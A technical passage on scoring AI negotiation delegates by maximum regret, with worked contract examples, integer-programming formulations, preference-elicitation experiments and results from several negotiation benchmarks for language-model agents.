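When two factors share a clause, a range for a single entry has no meaning by itself. If delivery appears in both, for example, we can add 10 to every entry with fast delivery in one factor and subtract 10 from the matching entries in the other without changing the utility of any contract. Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by fixing a reference contract. When they ask about one factor, they hold the connected clauses at their reference values, and they ask a few more questions about whole contracts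 to put the factors on a common scale.

### Finding the worst alternative to a signed contract

Suppose a contract has three clauses, which set the price (low or high), the delivery (fast or slow) and the warranty (included or not). One factor scores the price, and the other scores delivery and warranty together. The principal's statements give a range for each entry.

| Factor | Entry | Range |
|---|---|---|
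| Price | low | 50 to 60 |
| Price | high | 0 to 10 |
| Delivery and warranty | fast, with warranty | 40 to 50 |
| Delivery and warranty | fast, no warranty | 20 to 35 |
| Delivery and warranty | slow, with warranty | 15 to 30 |
| Delivery and warranty | slow, no warranty | 0 to 5 |

The counterparty refuses any contract that combines a low price with fast delivery, which leaves six of the eight combinations. The delegate signed the one with a high price, fast delivery and a warranty.

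For each factor, the local pairwise regret is the most by which the alternative's entry can exceed the signed contract's entry. This is the alternative's upper bound minus the signed contract's lower bound, or 0 if the entries are the same. The pairwise regret between the two contracts is the sum of these local regrets.

| Alternative | Price | Delivery and warranty | Pairwise regret |
|---|---|---|---|
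| Low, slow, warranty | 60 − 0 = 60 | 30 − 40 = −10 | 50 |
| Low, slow, no warranty | 60 − 0 = 60 | 5 − 40 = −35 | 25 |
| High, fast, no warranty | 0 | 35 − 40 = −5 | −5 |
| High, slow, warranty | 0 | 30 − 40 = −10 | −10 |
| High, slow, no warranty | 0 | 5 − 40 = −35 | −35 |

The signed contract has a maximum regret of 50, and the worst alternative (the witness) has a low price, slow delivery and a warranty. If we ignore the counterparty's refusal, the worst alternative has fast delivery instead, and the maximum regret rises to 60.

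In that second comparison, both contracts have fast delivery and a warranty. Any one principal values those clauses the same in both contracts, so the second factor cancels. A careless grader might miss this, subtract the lower bound of 40 from the upper bound of 50, and report a regret of 70. When a long contract differs from its rivals in only a few clauses, this cancellation removes most of the uncertainty.

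With billions of contracts, the grader cannot write out the table but can let an integer program search it. An integer program is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, each entry gets a variable that is 1 if the alternative contains that entry and 0 if it does not. Using initials for the entries, so that FW is fast delivery with a warranty and SN is slow delivery without one, the program is:

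maximise 60·Low + 0·High + 0·FW − 5·FN − 10·SW − 35·SN, subject to

- Low + High = 1
- FW + FN + SW + SN = 1
- Low + FW + FN ≤ 1

The third constraint represents the counterparty's refusal. The solution sets Low and SW to 1, for a total of 50. The program has one variable per entry, so its size grows with the factors rather than the number of possible contracts.

A classic result for choices with independent ranges also explains why one search is enough. As *An Iterated Dual Substitution Approach for Binary Integer Programming Problems* (Wu, Martello and colleagues, 2020) states, the worst case for a choice puts everything it includes at its lower bound and everything else at its upper bound. In our example, a high price is then worth 0, fast delivery with a warranty 40, a low price 60 and slow delivery with a warranty 30, so the signed contract is worth 40 and the best permitted contract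 90. The same utility function is the worst case against every alternative, so grading a contract for a partly known principal is no harder than finding the best contract for a fully known one.

### Comparisons between whole contracts

Suppose the principal adds a statement: "I prefer the contract you signed to a low price with slow delivery and no warranty." In terms of the entries, this means

high + FW ≥ low + SN

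The new statement doesn't change any of the ranges. A low price can still be worth 60, for instance, if a high price is worth 10 and fast delivery with a warranty is worth 50. But the entries can no longer vary independently. The worst case we used earlier violates the new statement because it had a low price worth 60, a high price worth 0 and fast delivery with a warranty worth 40.

The maximum regret falls from 50 to 30. The regret against the old witness is low − high + SW − FW, where low and high are the values of the two prices, and SW and FW are the values of slow and fast delivery with a warranty. The new statement limits low − high to at most FW − SN, where SN is the value of slow delivery without a warranty. The regret therefore cannot exceed SW − SN, which is at most 30. It reaches 30 when, for example, low = 50, high = 0, FW = 50, SW = 30 and SN = 0.

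A grader who keeps only the ranges would still report 50. Such shortcuts can make the score too high but never too low, because the ranges alone describe a larger set of utility functions that contains *U*.

To use the comparison, the solver has to choose the alternative and the utility function together. The objective now contains products, such as the unknown value of SW multiplied by the variable that shows whether the alternative includes it, so it is no longer linear. Boutilier and colleagues replace each product with a new variable *Y*. If *I* is the 0-or-1 variable, *v* is the unknown value and 30 is its upper bound, they require

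*Y* ≤ 30·*I* and *Y* ≤ *v*

*Y* cannot exceed 0 when *I* is 0, and it rises to *v* when *I* is 1 because the program is maximising. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which only some unknowns must be whole numbers. This formulation requires that no entry be negative, but a similar pair of constraints covers negative entries.

In Braziunas and Boutilier's model, each factor's values are multiplied by an unknown scale, which creates further products. If every statement about those values concerns a single factor, small linear programs can compute the local regrets in advance, and the same kind of substitution then makes the remaining problem linear. This shortcut does not work when comparisons link values in different factors.

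### The baseline needs a second search

So far we have taken the signed contract as given and searched only for its witness. To report the excess as well, the grader needs the minimax regret, which requires searching for the contract with the smallest maximum regret.

In the three-clause contract, this baseline is 0 with or without the extra comparison, because a low price with slow delivery and a warranty is the best permitted contract under every function in *U*. The excess of the delegate that signed the expensive, fast contract is therefore its whole score. From the ranges alone, we also know that it lost the principal at least 5, since the better contract is worth at least 65 and the signed one at most 60.

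Larger problems are usually harder. One witness is enough to prove that a contract has a regret of at least 50, but to prove that some contract has a regret of at most 10, we have to produce the contract and rule out every possible witness against it. Finding the shortest route through a road network shows how much difficulty the search for the best option can add. When travel times are known only within ranges, computing the maximum regret of one route takes a single ordinary shortest-path calculation, by the result that Wu and colleagues state. But finding the route with the lowest maximum regret is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

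Grüne, Orlin and Wulf (2026), in *Linear Objective Problems*, prove a stronger result for problems where finding the best option is already hard. One is the knapsack problem, in which someone picks the most valuable items that fit within a limit. A delegate faces it when each extra clause uses up part of what the counterparty will concede. For this and more than 50 other problems, minimising maximum regret under independent ranges is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, any integer program that expresses the whole minimisation must then be exponentially large, at least in principle.

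The minimax regret is quick to approximate when the ranges are independent. Wu and colleagues cite a proof that the best option at the midpoints of all the ranges has a maximum regret of at most twice the minimax regret. If this midpoint contract scores 12, the minimax regret is between 6 and 12, and a delegate whose contract scores 50 has an excess between 38 and 44. That is often precise enough to show whether the regret is due to the delegate or to the vague instructions.

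### Adding constraints only when they matter

The exact minimisation has one constraint for every possible alternative, but most alternatives never matter. Boutilier and colleagues therefore start with a single alternative and add others only when a witness search turns them up. Their method, constraint generation, repeats three steps:

1. Find the contract with the lowest maximum regret against the alternatives collected so far.
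2. Search all the alternatives for that contract's true witness.
3. If the witness causes more regret than step 1 reported, add it to the collection and start again. Otherwise stop.

We can follow this with the deals P, Q and R, whose pairwise regrets we already know, starting from P.

| Round | Alternatives collected | Deal chosen in step 1 | Regret in step 1 | True maximum regret | Witness added |
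|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P | 0 | 20 | R |
| 2 | P, R | Q | 13 | 13 | none |

Step 1 gives a lower bound on the minimax regret, because its adversary can choose from only some of the alternatives. Step 2 gives an upper bound, since the grader has found a deal that achieves that score. The bounds are 0 and 20 after the first round, and they meet at 13 after the second. The method never had to add Q as an alternative.

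Results from 2006 show that a few alternatives can be enough to compute minimax regret. Boutilier and colleagues computed it for a house-buying problem with 47,775,744 configurations in 0.48 seconds, after generating seven constraints. Their car-rental problem, with 26 attributes and 61,917,360,000 configurations, took 15 seconds and 63 constraints. They used the solver CPLEX 9.0 on 3.0 GHz PCs. In random problems with 30 attributes, an average of 47 out of about 28 quadrillion constraints was enough.

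Those two short times came from ranges the researchers chose by hand. With random ranges, both the time and the number of constraints grew exponentially as the ranges widened, and some car-rental problems took far longer. Time also grew exponentially with the number of attributes. Boutilier and colleagues say the number of constraints stayed small largely because of how the utility functions were structured, so a contract whose clauses all affect one another may be much harder to score.

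They also describe a compact program that handles all the alternatives at once by working through the clauses one by one. Its size grows exponentially with how interdependent the clauses are, which is consistent with the result of Grüne and colleagues. They found that constraint generation was usually much faster in practice.

Braziunas and Boutilier later needed about a second for a car-rental problem of similar size, even with a more complicated model. Yet *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) describes regret-based updates as needing too much computation for some real-time uses, and fits a statistical model of the user's answers instead. Wu and colleagues improved the best known solutions for several standard test problems, so the previous best solutions had not reached the minimax regret. A grader who used them as a baseline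 would have underestimated the excess over minimax regret.

In their 2023 tests, Benabbou and colleagues avoided the full calculation by computing regret only within a population of 20 candidate solutions, which they kept replacing. The tests involved choosing from 100 items with five objectives. With weighted sums, a whole run took 1.28 seconds on a laptop processor, including processing about 43 simulated answers, and the final choice was on average 0.09% worse than the best one. This is a good way to find a solution, but for grading one, the regret within a population is only a lower bound on the maximum regret, because the worst alternative may be outside the population.

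### Errors that raise the score and errors that lower it

A grader may have to stop the solver before it finishes. Sanabria (2026), in *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster*, addresses this problem for plans that station ambulances and other vehicles. The unknowns there are the probabilities of different operating conditions rather than a principal's weights, but the structure is the same. Comparing a plan with one rival takes a linear program, and searching all the rivals takes a mixed-integer program. If time runs out, the largest regret found so far is a lower bound on the maximum regret, and the solver's bound on what it could still find is an upper bound. Sanabria recommends reporting both.

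The usual errors have predictable directions:

| Error | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The grader stops the search early and reports the best witness so far | Too low, or correct |
| *A* omits deals that were available | Too low, or correct |
| The ranges are too wide, or the grader ignores comparisons | Too high, or correct |
| *A* includes deals that the counterparty would have refused | Too high, or correct |

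Errors in opposite directions are dangerous together because a score that is too low can look cautious. In the three-clause contract, the maximum regret is 30 once we include the principal's comparison. A grader who ignores that comparison uses ranges that are too loose, and a long enough search would give 50. If the grader also stops early, having examined only the contract with a low price, slow delivery and no warranty, the reported regret is 25. The grader might defend this score as cautious because the ranges were too loose, but it is below the correct one.

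A grader can still get reliable limits from loose ranges by checking the witness's utility function against the principal's statements. The solver's upper bound is valid even if *U* is too large, but the lower bound is valid only if that function satisfies every statement. Here, the check rules out 25 as a lower bound, because the function behind it values the rejected contract at 65 and the signed one at 40, although the principal said they preferred the signed one.

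The excess needs more care because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. To get its upper bound, the grader subtracts the lower bound on the minimax regret from the upper bound on the signed deal's score. To get its lower bound, the grader subtracts the upper bound on the minimax regret from the lower bound on the score. If we had stopped after the first round with P, Q and R, we would have known that P scores 20 and that the minimax regret is between 0 and 20, so P's excess could have been anything from 0 to 20. Subtracting only the lower bound on the minimax regret would suggest that the delegate could have avoided the entire 20, when the true excess is 7.

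Rounding can cause errors too. Solvers treat a variable as 0 if it is within perhaps a millionth of 0. Suppose a grader enters 100,000,000 as a safe upper bound in the constraint on *Y*. If *I* is one millionth, *Y* can still reach 100, and the solver may credit the alternative with a clause it does not contain. Tight upper bounds make this much less likely. The grader should also recalculate the utilities of the witness and the signed contract by simple addition. A score of 0.000001 may reflect only the solver's tolerance.

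### What to report with the score

A score of 30 is hard to check by itself. For the three-clause contract, a useful record would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Consistent set *U* | The six ranges, plus the principal's preference for the signed contract over a low price with slow delivery and no warranty |
| Set of alternatives *A* | Every combination of the three clauses except a low price with fast delivery |
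| Witness | Low price, slow delivery, warranty; low = 50, high = 0, FW = 50, FN = 20, SW = 30, SN = 0 |
| Solver's bounds on the maximum regret | 30 and 30 |
| Solver's bounds on the minimax regret | 0 and 0 |

A reader can use the witness to check, without a solver, that the maximum regret is at least 30. Its contract is worth 80 under the listed values and the signed contract is worth 50, so the loss is 30. The values also satisfy the comparison, since the rejected contract is worth 50 too. It is harder to verify that the maximum regret is at most 30, because that claim covers all the alternatives that the reader cannot see. To check it, a reader can run the program again from *U* and *A*.

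The record also shows which assumptions affect the score. A reader who doubts that the counterparty would have refused a low price with fast delivery can remove that line from *A* and recalculate. The score rises from 30 to 50, while the principal's preferences and the signed contract stay the same.

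## Experiments on maximum regret with simulated and human users

If the principal's real utility function is in *U*, the true loss cannot exceed the maximum regret, but it may be far smaller. Measuring the difference requires knowing the user's real utility function, so most of the experiments use simulated users.

A simulated user is a utility function that a program draws at random and hides from the recommender, the system that suggests an option. The program uses this function to answer the recommender's questions, and each answer can shrink *U*. In tests of maximum regret, the recommender then picks the option with the lowest maximum regret, and this lowest value is the minimax regret. The experimenter can use the hidden function to calculate the user's actual loss from that choice.

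### How far the loss was below the score

Viappiani and Boutilier measured both quantities on 187 real listings from a student rental database, each with ten features such as price, size and distance to the university. For each question, the simulated user picked a favourite from several listings. With three listings per question, the true loss reached zero after about 25 questions on average, and the maximum regret after about 35. With five listings, they reached zero after about 10 and 20 questions. The recommender therefore typically found the best listing roughly ten questions before the answers proved it was the best.

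The gap between minimax regret and average true loss also seems to have been large early on, judging by the charts for these tests, which plot regret on a scale from 0 to 5 and loss from 0 to 1.

Maximum regret and true loss can give different impressions of the same recommender. One of the methods tested asked users to choose among the three listings with the lowest individual maximum regrets. For the first 35 questions, its maximum regret fell no faster than if it had asked about random listings. Judged by that measure alone, its questions would have seemed to achieve almost nothing. Yet its recommendations had fairly low true losses, though higher than those of the best methods.

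Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010) found an even larger gap in a harder problem in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*. Their users care about a quality such as the safety of a car, but each defines it differently. A parent may mean child restraints and air bags, while someone who drives fast may mean brakes and roll bars. The recommender knows neither how the user defines the quality nor how much the user values it, so the adversary can choose both. A delegate faces the same difficulty when its principal asks for a "reliable" supplier.

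The simulated products had 20 yes-or-no features, and about 2,100 combinations were available. Before the first question, the maximum regret averaged about 60% of the utility of the product the adversary chose. Halving it took around 12 questions, but after 10 the true loss had already fallen to about 2% of the initial regret. If the halving and the 2% are measured against the same initial regret, as they appear to be, the maximum regret after 10 questions was at least 25 times the true loss. The recommender found the best product after about 30 questions on average.

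### Why the gap can be so large

The adversary can set every unknown value against the recommended option at once, whereas a randomly drawn user rarely has values that are all so unfavorable to it. For example, suppose a signed contract and one alternative differ in several clauses. In each clause, the alternative may be worth anything from 1 less to 1 more than the signed version. All differences in that range are equally likely, and they are independent across clauses.

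| Clauses that differ | Maximum regret | Average true loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.52 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.03 | 19 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.30 | 43 |

Maximum regret grows in proportion to the number of clauses. Average loss grows much more slowly because gains in some clauses offset losses in others.

This depends on the clauses being independent. If one preference determines all the values, they rise and fall together, and the ratio is 4 however many clauses there are. A principal in a hurry, for example, may prefer the faster option in every clause that affects timing. Experiments that draw each value separately, as Viappiani and Boutilier's do, may therefore understate the typical loss, relative to the score, for real principals.

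### Simulations that measured only the score

Simulations published in 2006 used the car-rental and house-buying problems whose computing times we gave earlier. The published results tracked minimax regret but did not include true loss. Some simulated customers had values drawn uniformly from the allowed ranges, and others had values more likely to be near the middle. All answered every question accurately.

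For car rental, the minimax regret fell from about 18% of the best option's utility to under 2% after 80 questions. For house buying, it fell from 40% to under 5% after about 120. Since accurate answers always leave the true function in *U*, the customers' average losses must also have been below 2% and 5%, though how far below is unknown.

In the same simulations, learning more about a person did not necessarily lower the score by much. With one method, every question was about the value with the widest remaining range. This method performed poorly because many of its questions were about combinations of features that no available product had. The better methods used questions about the recommended product or its witness. To lower its principal's maximum regret, a delegate should similarly ask about the deals in contention.

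### Dividing resources among cooperative managers

The data-centre experiment that Boutilier and colleagues first presented in 2003 comes closer to negotiation, because several parties compete for the same resources. A central provisioner divides the resources among three or four workload managers. Each manager serves two classes of customers, whose contracts pay well for response times below a threshold and almost nothing above it, so a small change in a manager's share can greatly change its revenue.

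The provisioner started with four points on each manager's revenue curve and asked each manager for one more point per round. The researchers compared three ways to choose that point:

- at random
- by repeatedly halving every interval between known points
- in the middle of an interval that contained the manager's share under either the current allocation or its witness

The third method reduced regret fastest, at a roughly exponential rate. Regret fell more slowly with four managers than with three. The researchers present these results as curves from sample runs and give no regret values in the text. They did not compare the regret with the revenue that the data centre actually lost, so the experiment does not show how close the loss was to the limit that regret places on it. In a follow-up, Patrascu, Boutilier and colleagues (2005) report new ways of choosing questions that find near-optimal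 allocations from very little information about the managers' revenue.

The managers in this experiment all want to maximise the organisation's total revenue, so they report their own revenue truthfully. A party with opposed interests would have a reason to lie. In a hypothetical case where the provisioner has ten servers to divide between managers A and B in blocks of five, A might exaggerate what it could earn with all ten.

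| Servers for A and B | A's true revenue | B's true revenue | True total | Total with A's false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 120 |
| 5 and 5 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The provisioner gives A all ten servers. According to the reports, no other division is better, so the maximum regret is 0, but the organisation has actually lost 50.

In a delegated negotiation, the principal resembles a cooperative manager because honest answers help the delegate get a better deal. The counterparty lacks this incentive. A supplier that falsely claims it could not have delivered sooner may persuade a grader to remove good deals from *A*, which can make the delegate's maximum regret too low. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about learning a principal's preferences than about finding out what the counterparty would have accepted.

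### Studies with people

Researchers cannot directly observe a real person's utility function, so to estimate the loss they need another standard, such as the option the person chooses after carefully examining the whole catalogue. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute, since the employees in Anthropic's market rated deals made by the stronger and weaker models almost equally.

In *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) had 40 people use UTPREF, which helps students find rental accommodation. The system keeps an incomplete model of what each person wants, in which the value of one feature can depend on others, and uses minimax regret to recommend a place. They examined whether minimax regret finds optimal or nearly optimal accommodation, whether people understand and accept it as a criterion, and whether questions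 that are valid in decision theory give a more accurate picture of people's preferences.

Accuracy and acceptance need separate tests. Someone may like a recommended flat without understanding why the system chose it, and someone who understands minimax regret may still find it too cautious. All the measurements of true loss above come from simulations, and the design of the UTPREF study does not by itself show that real people's losses were as far below the scores as simulated users' losses were.

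People are likely to differ from simulated users. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* cites strong psychological evidence that people may depart systematically from expected utility theory, on which the usual questions about lotteries are based. The weights learned in the heart-transplant study also failed to predict about a quarter of people's further answers.

One mistaken answer can leave the true utility function outside *U*. Suppose a principal's actual weight on price is 0.45, and the deals P, Q and R are available. The principal is asked whether price matters at least as much as delivery and mistakenly says yes. *U* then contains only weights from 0.5 to 0.7, and P has a maximum regret of 0. But P is worth 52.5 to this principal and R is worth 57.5, so the principal loses 5 by signing P.

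Viappiani and Boutilier simulated users who make mistakes, but only to test their probabilistic method, which allows for wrong answers and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. These users were more likely to make a mistake when two options were almost equally good. When mistakes were frequent, one version of the method usually found the best house in a set of 506 but got stuck on a worse one in a few runs. In the tests of maximum regret, the simulated users made no such mistakes, so the score could never fall below the true loss.

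*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* also studies rental housing, but it measures ranking accuracy instead of regret. Its method starts with an interview by a language model, then learns preferences from comparisons between pairs of homes. In tests on listings from two European cities, the paper reports a 12% improvement in how accurately the learned preferences rank pairs of homes. This measure counts all mistakes equally, whereas regret depends on their size. A system that often confuses nearly equal homes may therefore have lower regret than one that makes fewer mistakes but recommends a terrible home.

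### From recommendations to signed deals

All the experiments that compared maximum regret with true loss tested a recommender that minimises maximum regret, so its choice always had an excess of 0. A delegate may choose a deal for different reasons, so the typical gap between score and loss may also differ.

Suppose a delegate signs a poor deal that scores 30 on both price and delivery when P, Q and R were available. The deal is worth 30 at every *w*, while the best alternative is worth between 55 and 65. The poor deal's maximum regret is therefore 35, and every principal whose weight is in the range loses at least 25. Assuming from the simulations of ambiguous product features that the real loss was probably a twenty-fifth of the maximum regret would greatly underestimate it.

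The simulations also don't test whether the score ranks different delegates correctly. They follow one recommender, whose score and users' losses both tend to fall as it learns more from its questions. But someone comparing delegates may have to rank two deals using the same *U*. For example, Q scores better than P but is the worse deal over 65% of the range from 0.3 to 0.7.

The recommenders also chose from known catalogues or from products allowed by explicit rules, and no seller could refuse a sale, so the experimenters knew *A* exactly. A grader of negotiated deals usually has to estimate *A*, and the simulations did not test how much this would weaken the link between score and loss.

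A more direct test would have several delegates negotiate for the same simulated principals, with counterparties whose limits the experimenter knows. The experimenter could calculate each deal's maximum regret from the principal's statements and its true loss from the hidden utility function, then check how often the deal with the lower maximum regret also had the lower true loss. Repeating the calculation with an estimated *A* would show how many ranking errors come from not knowing what the counterparty would have accepted.

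## How tests of AI negotiators decide what the best available deal was

Suppose a delegate is buying a used camera for a principal who would pay at most $100. The seller would accept $60 but doesn't say so. The seller asks for $95, then $88, then $84, and the delegate pays $84. A competent negotiator with the same information could have brought the price down to $72. The principal's loss depends on which prices the grader includes in the set of alternatives, *A*.

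| Deals in *A* | Lowest price in *A* | Regret of paying $84 |
|---|---|---|
| Every price from zero up | $0 | $84 |
| Prices both sides would accept | $60 | $24 |
| Prices the seller actually offered | $84 | $0 |
| Prices a competent negotiator could have reached | $72 | $12 |

If *A* contains every price the contract could state, including $0, the grader penalizes the delegate for not getting the camera for free. The regret would still be $84 even if the seller's limit were $83 and the delegate had bargained very well.

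If the grader chooses the best available deal from the zone of possible agreement, which is the range of prices both sides would accept, it penalizes the delegate for not knowing the seller's limit. If that limit is $60, even an excellent negotiator will rarely get the price that low, because sellers usually hide their limits.

If *A* contains only the seller's offers, the only mistake a grader can detect is turning down a good offer and later accepting a worse one. A delegate that immediately accepts $95 has a regret of 0, because $95 is then the only offer in *A*. The same is true of any delegate that accepts the first offer, however bad it is. Bargaining can only raise the regret. If a delegate turns down $84 and later accepts $88, the regret is $4, even though the principal pays $7 less than if the delegate had accepted $95.

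Agents accept the first offer often enough for this to matter. The announcement of Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a 2026 test of agents that act for a user, cites an earlier simulated market in which agents accepted the first proposal up to 93% of the time.

Comparing the delegate's deal with the prices a competent negotiator could have reached divides the $24 into two parts. Better bargaining would have saved the principal $12, and only someone who knew the seller's limit could have counted on saving the other $12. This comparison is the fairest way to judge the delegate, but the grader has to define "competent", and a stricter definition makes every delegate look worse.

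A grader can add "no agreement" to any of these sets. The principal values it the same as paying $100, so adding it changes none of the figures in the table, but it matters when a delegate goes past the principal's limit. If the seller's only offer is $105 and the delegate takes it, the regret is 0 against the offers alone and $5 once *A* includes "no agreement". A delegate that walks away without buying the camera has a regret of $16 against the offers, $28 against the reachable prices and $40 against the prices both sides would accept. If no price suits both sides, walking away has a regret of 0.

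### Comparing a deal with the other side's limit

Microsoft tests agents on two tasks. In one, a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent over a single product. In the other, an assistant with access to the user's calendar answers a request for a meeting. Each negotiation lasts at most ten rounds, and Gemini 3 Flash always plays the other side.

Within the zone of possible agreement, the main score, outcome optimality, is 1 for the user's best outcome and 0 for the other side's best. Paying $84 for the camera would score (100 − 84) / (100 − 60) = 0.40. The remaining 0.60 is the $24 regret divided by the $40 width of the zone, so outcome optimality is a rescaled regret, with *A* as the set of prices both sides would accept.

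All four models that Microsoft tested completed nearly every task. In haggling, however, their scores were at or near 0, so the buyers paid close to the highest price they would have accepted. Scores for meetings were higher but still averaged below the midpoint. Explicit instructions to consult every source and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's scores by 0.21 for meetings and 0.12 for haggling, but hardly changed GPT-4.1's.

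In the calendar task, the zone contains the times when both people are free, and each time has a value to the user between 0 and 1. Suppose these values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the assistant books the time worth 0.6. Its score is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If both people were also free at a time worth only 0.1, the same booking would score 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.63. This sensitivity to bad alternatives is a weakness of dividing by the range of *A*.

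*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures price deals against the same zone in a benchmark called *TERMS-Bench*. The agents buy or sell one item over at most ten rounds. The counterpart is a program whose limit, urgency and bargaining stance are hidden from the agent. A language model puts the program's moves into words but cannot change them. Each of the 13 models tested played the same 1,800 negotiations, and in 600 of them no price suited both sides.

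Where a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the zone on average, the highest share, and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro captured 52%. Doubao closed 99.9% of these deals, slightly more than Claude's 99.3%. GPT-4o-mini captured 19%, less than the 39% captured by a simple program that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the shortfall came from not knowing the other side's limit. In one series, GPT-5 captured 52% of the zone without help. When the researchers told it how the counterpart's program worked, along with the counterpart's urgency and stance, its share rose to about 62%. When they also told it the limit, its share rose to 97%. A score based on the zone therefore penalizes GPT-5 heavily for information it did not have. But GPT-4o-mini captured only 18% even when it knew the limit, so missing information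 does not explain its poor results.

Not knowing the limit doesn't fully excuse GPT-5's shortfall. A better negotiator might have learned more about the limit from the counterpart's offers, or got a better price without that information.

In a commercial version of the test, the agent resells what it buys. Zhang and colleagues add up its profits over all the negotiations in which a profitable deal was possible, and they call the share of the best possible total that the agent failed to earn the "regret rate". Over a set of 192 scenarios, it was 29% for Claude Opus 4.6, 50% for the best simple program and 80% for GPT-4o-mini.

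Adding up dollars gives large orders more influence than averaging percentages does. Suppose an agent loses $5 of a possible $10 on one deal and $100 of a possible $1,000 on another. Its average loss is 30%, but its regret rate is about 10%.

The regret rate also counts missed deals, which an average over signed deals would leave out. GPT-4o-mini walked away 66% of the time. Its average profit margin was close to those of other weak agents, but their regret rates differed by tens of percentage points. According to the *TERMS-Bench* project page, a deal beyond the agent's limit counts as a loss rather than as zero, so an agent can't improve its total by closing bad deals.

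### Comparing it with what the delegate could have reached

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, uses a different best deal in SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the test of agents that bargain under pressure. Its 1,764 scenarios combine 252 situations, such as refunds, hospital bills and private sales, with seven tactics by the other side. For each agreement, Liu calculates

surplus = (*v* − *r*) / (*v*\* − *r*)

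where *v* is the value of the agreement to the principal, *r* is the value at the principal's limit, and *v*\* is the best value that a faithful agent can reach in that scenario. Failing to agree scores 0, and an agreement beyond the limit scores below 0. If the best reachable price for the camera is $72, then paying $84 scores 16 / 28 = 0.57. The same purchase scored 0.40 when we used the seller's limit.

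The word "faithful" also restricts *A*. If the agent could get a bigger refund only by sending a document the principal refused to share, that refund would not belong in *A*.

The other side follows fixed rules here too, but its limit can change during the negotiation. For example, it may concede more after the delegate shows a valid receipt, and more again after the delegate escalates the complaint. Suppose a refund desk will pay up to $100 without a receipt and up to $160 with one. A delegate that has a receipt but settles for $95 without showing it gets $5 less than the desk's limit at that moment, and $65 less than the limit with a receipt. An evaluator who uses only the desk's final limit would count the $5 and miss the delegate's main mistake, which was not showing the receipt.

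The delegate can also put good deals out of reach. In one of Liu's scenarios, an internet company offered a $140 credit on a bill. The agent asked for $165 but revealed that its principal would accept $145, and the two sides settled at $145. That was the best offer the agent received, so its regret against the offers is 0, although it gained nothing beyond the principal's limit. To catch such mistakes, the grader has to draw *A* from the deals that were reachable when the negotiation began.

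Liu measured how much revealing the limit reduces surplus by adding one sentence to a rule-based agent's messages. The agent's average surplus fell from 0.70 to 0, with every agreement exactly at the principal's limit. Adding a similar sentence to the messages of two language models reduced their surplus by 0.30 and 0.32 on average, counting only cases where they reached agreement both with and without the sentence and had not revealed the limit themselves. These conditions are harsh because the opposing program always exploits a limit that it learns. Liu notes that language models in that program's position often fail to do so.

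Among the 17 open-weight models, Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the highest average surplus, at 0.32. That is 0.68 below the best a faithful agent could do, but only 0.38 below the rule-based agent, which had the same information about each scenario. The rule-based agent's fairly simple strategy therefore captured a little over half of the surplus that Gemma missed. The comparison somewhat favors the rule-based agent, because Liu knew how the scenarios were built when writing it.

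A program like this makes "competent" less arbitrary because its results are known to be achievable, though it may not be the best possible negotiator. Zhang and colleagues tested what was achievable in another way, by letting an optimiser rewrite GPT-5's bargaining instructions using only information that a deployed agent would have. GPT-5's score, which counts correct decisions to walk away as well as gains from deals, rose from 0.67 to 0.78 on new negotiations. That closed only 38% of the gap to the researchers' theoretical reference.

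### When a model does better than the oracle

That theoretical reference is an oracle, a policy that is supposed to bargain as well as possible against the counterpart's program. Zhang and colleagues compute it by dynamic programming. They start with the last round, where the oracle accepts an offer, makes a final one or leaves, and find the best move in every situation it might face. They then work backward to the first round, choosing the best moves in each round given what will follow.

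The oracle starts with probabilities for the counterpart's possible limits, degrees of urgency and stances, and updates them after every move. It is not given the actual limit. Its advantages over a language model are that it has the rules of the counterpart's program and directly receives the cues that the model has to infer from the wording of messages. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76% of the oracle's result.

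To find out why models fall short, the researchers ran each of them under three conditions:

- with no help
- with the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits
- with the true traits, including the limit

They then divided the gap between the unaided model and the oracle into three parts. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities closed 1% of the gap, and giving it the true traits closed another 130%. The three parts add up to 100%, so the last one, between the fully informed model and the oracle, must be about −31%, which means the fully informed model did better than the oracle. If the unaided model had earned $10 per negotiation and the oracle $20, the fully informed model would have earned about $23.

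Zhang and colleagues attribute such results to the approximations in the oracle. To keep the calculation manageable, the oracle uses only about 300 combinations of hidden traits and 50 prices. Prices in the main test span 100 units, so the oracle's prices are about 2 apart. If a seller's limit is 61 and the oracle can offer only even prices, the oracle cannot buy for less than 62, while a language model can offer 61.

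A second explanation is that the model had more information than the oracle. The oracle had to act on probabilities, while the informed model could make an offer just inside the counterpart's true limit, so it could beat the oracle even if it was the weaker negotiator.

Whether 61 belongs in *A* depends on which explanation is right. If a coarse grid kept the oracle from naming 61, that price was reachable and *A* should have included it. Regret measured against the oracle's price would then be too low for every delegate, and negative for one that paid 61. But if the model got 61 only because someone told it the limit, a delegate without that information couldn't have been expected to get that price. Both sides would still accept 61, but counting it as reachable would unfairly lower the delegate's grade.

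The published shares do not separate these causes, but an experiment that also gave the oracle the true limit could help. If the informed model still won by a clear margin, the grid would be the likely reason, and a finer grid should reduce the difference.

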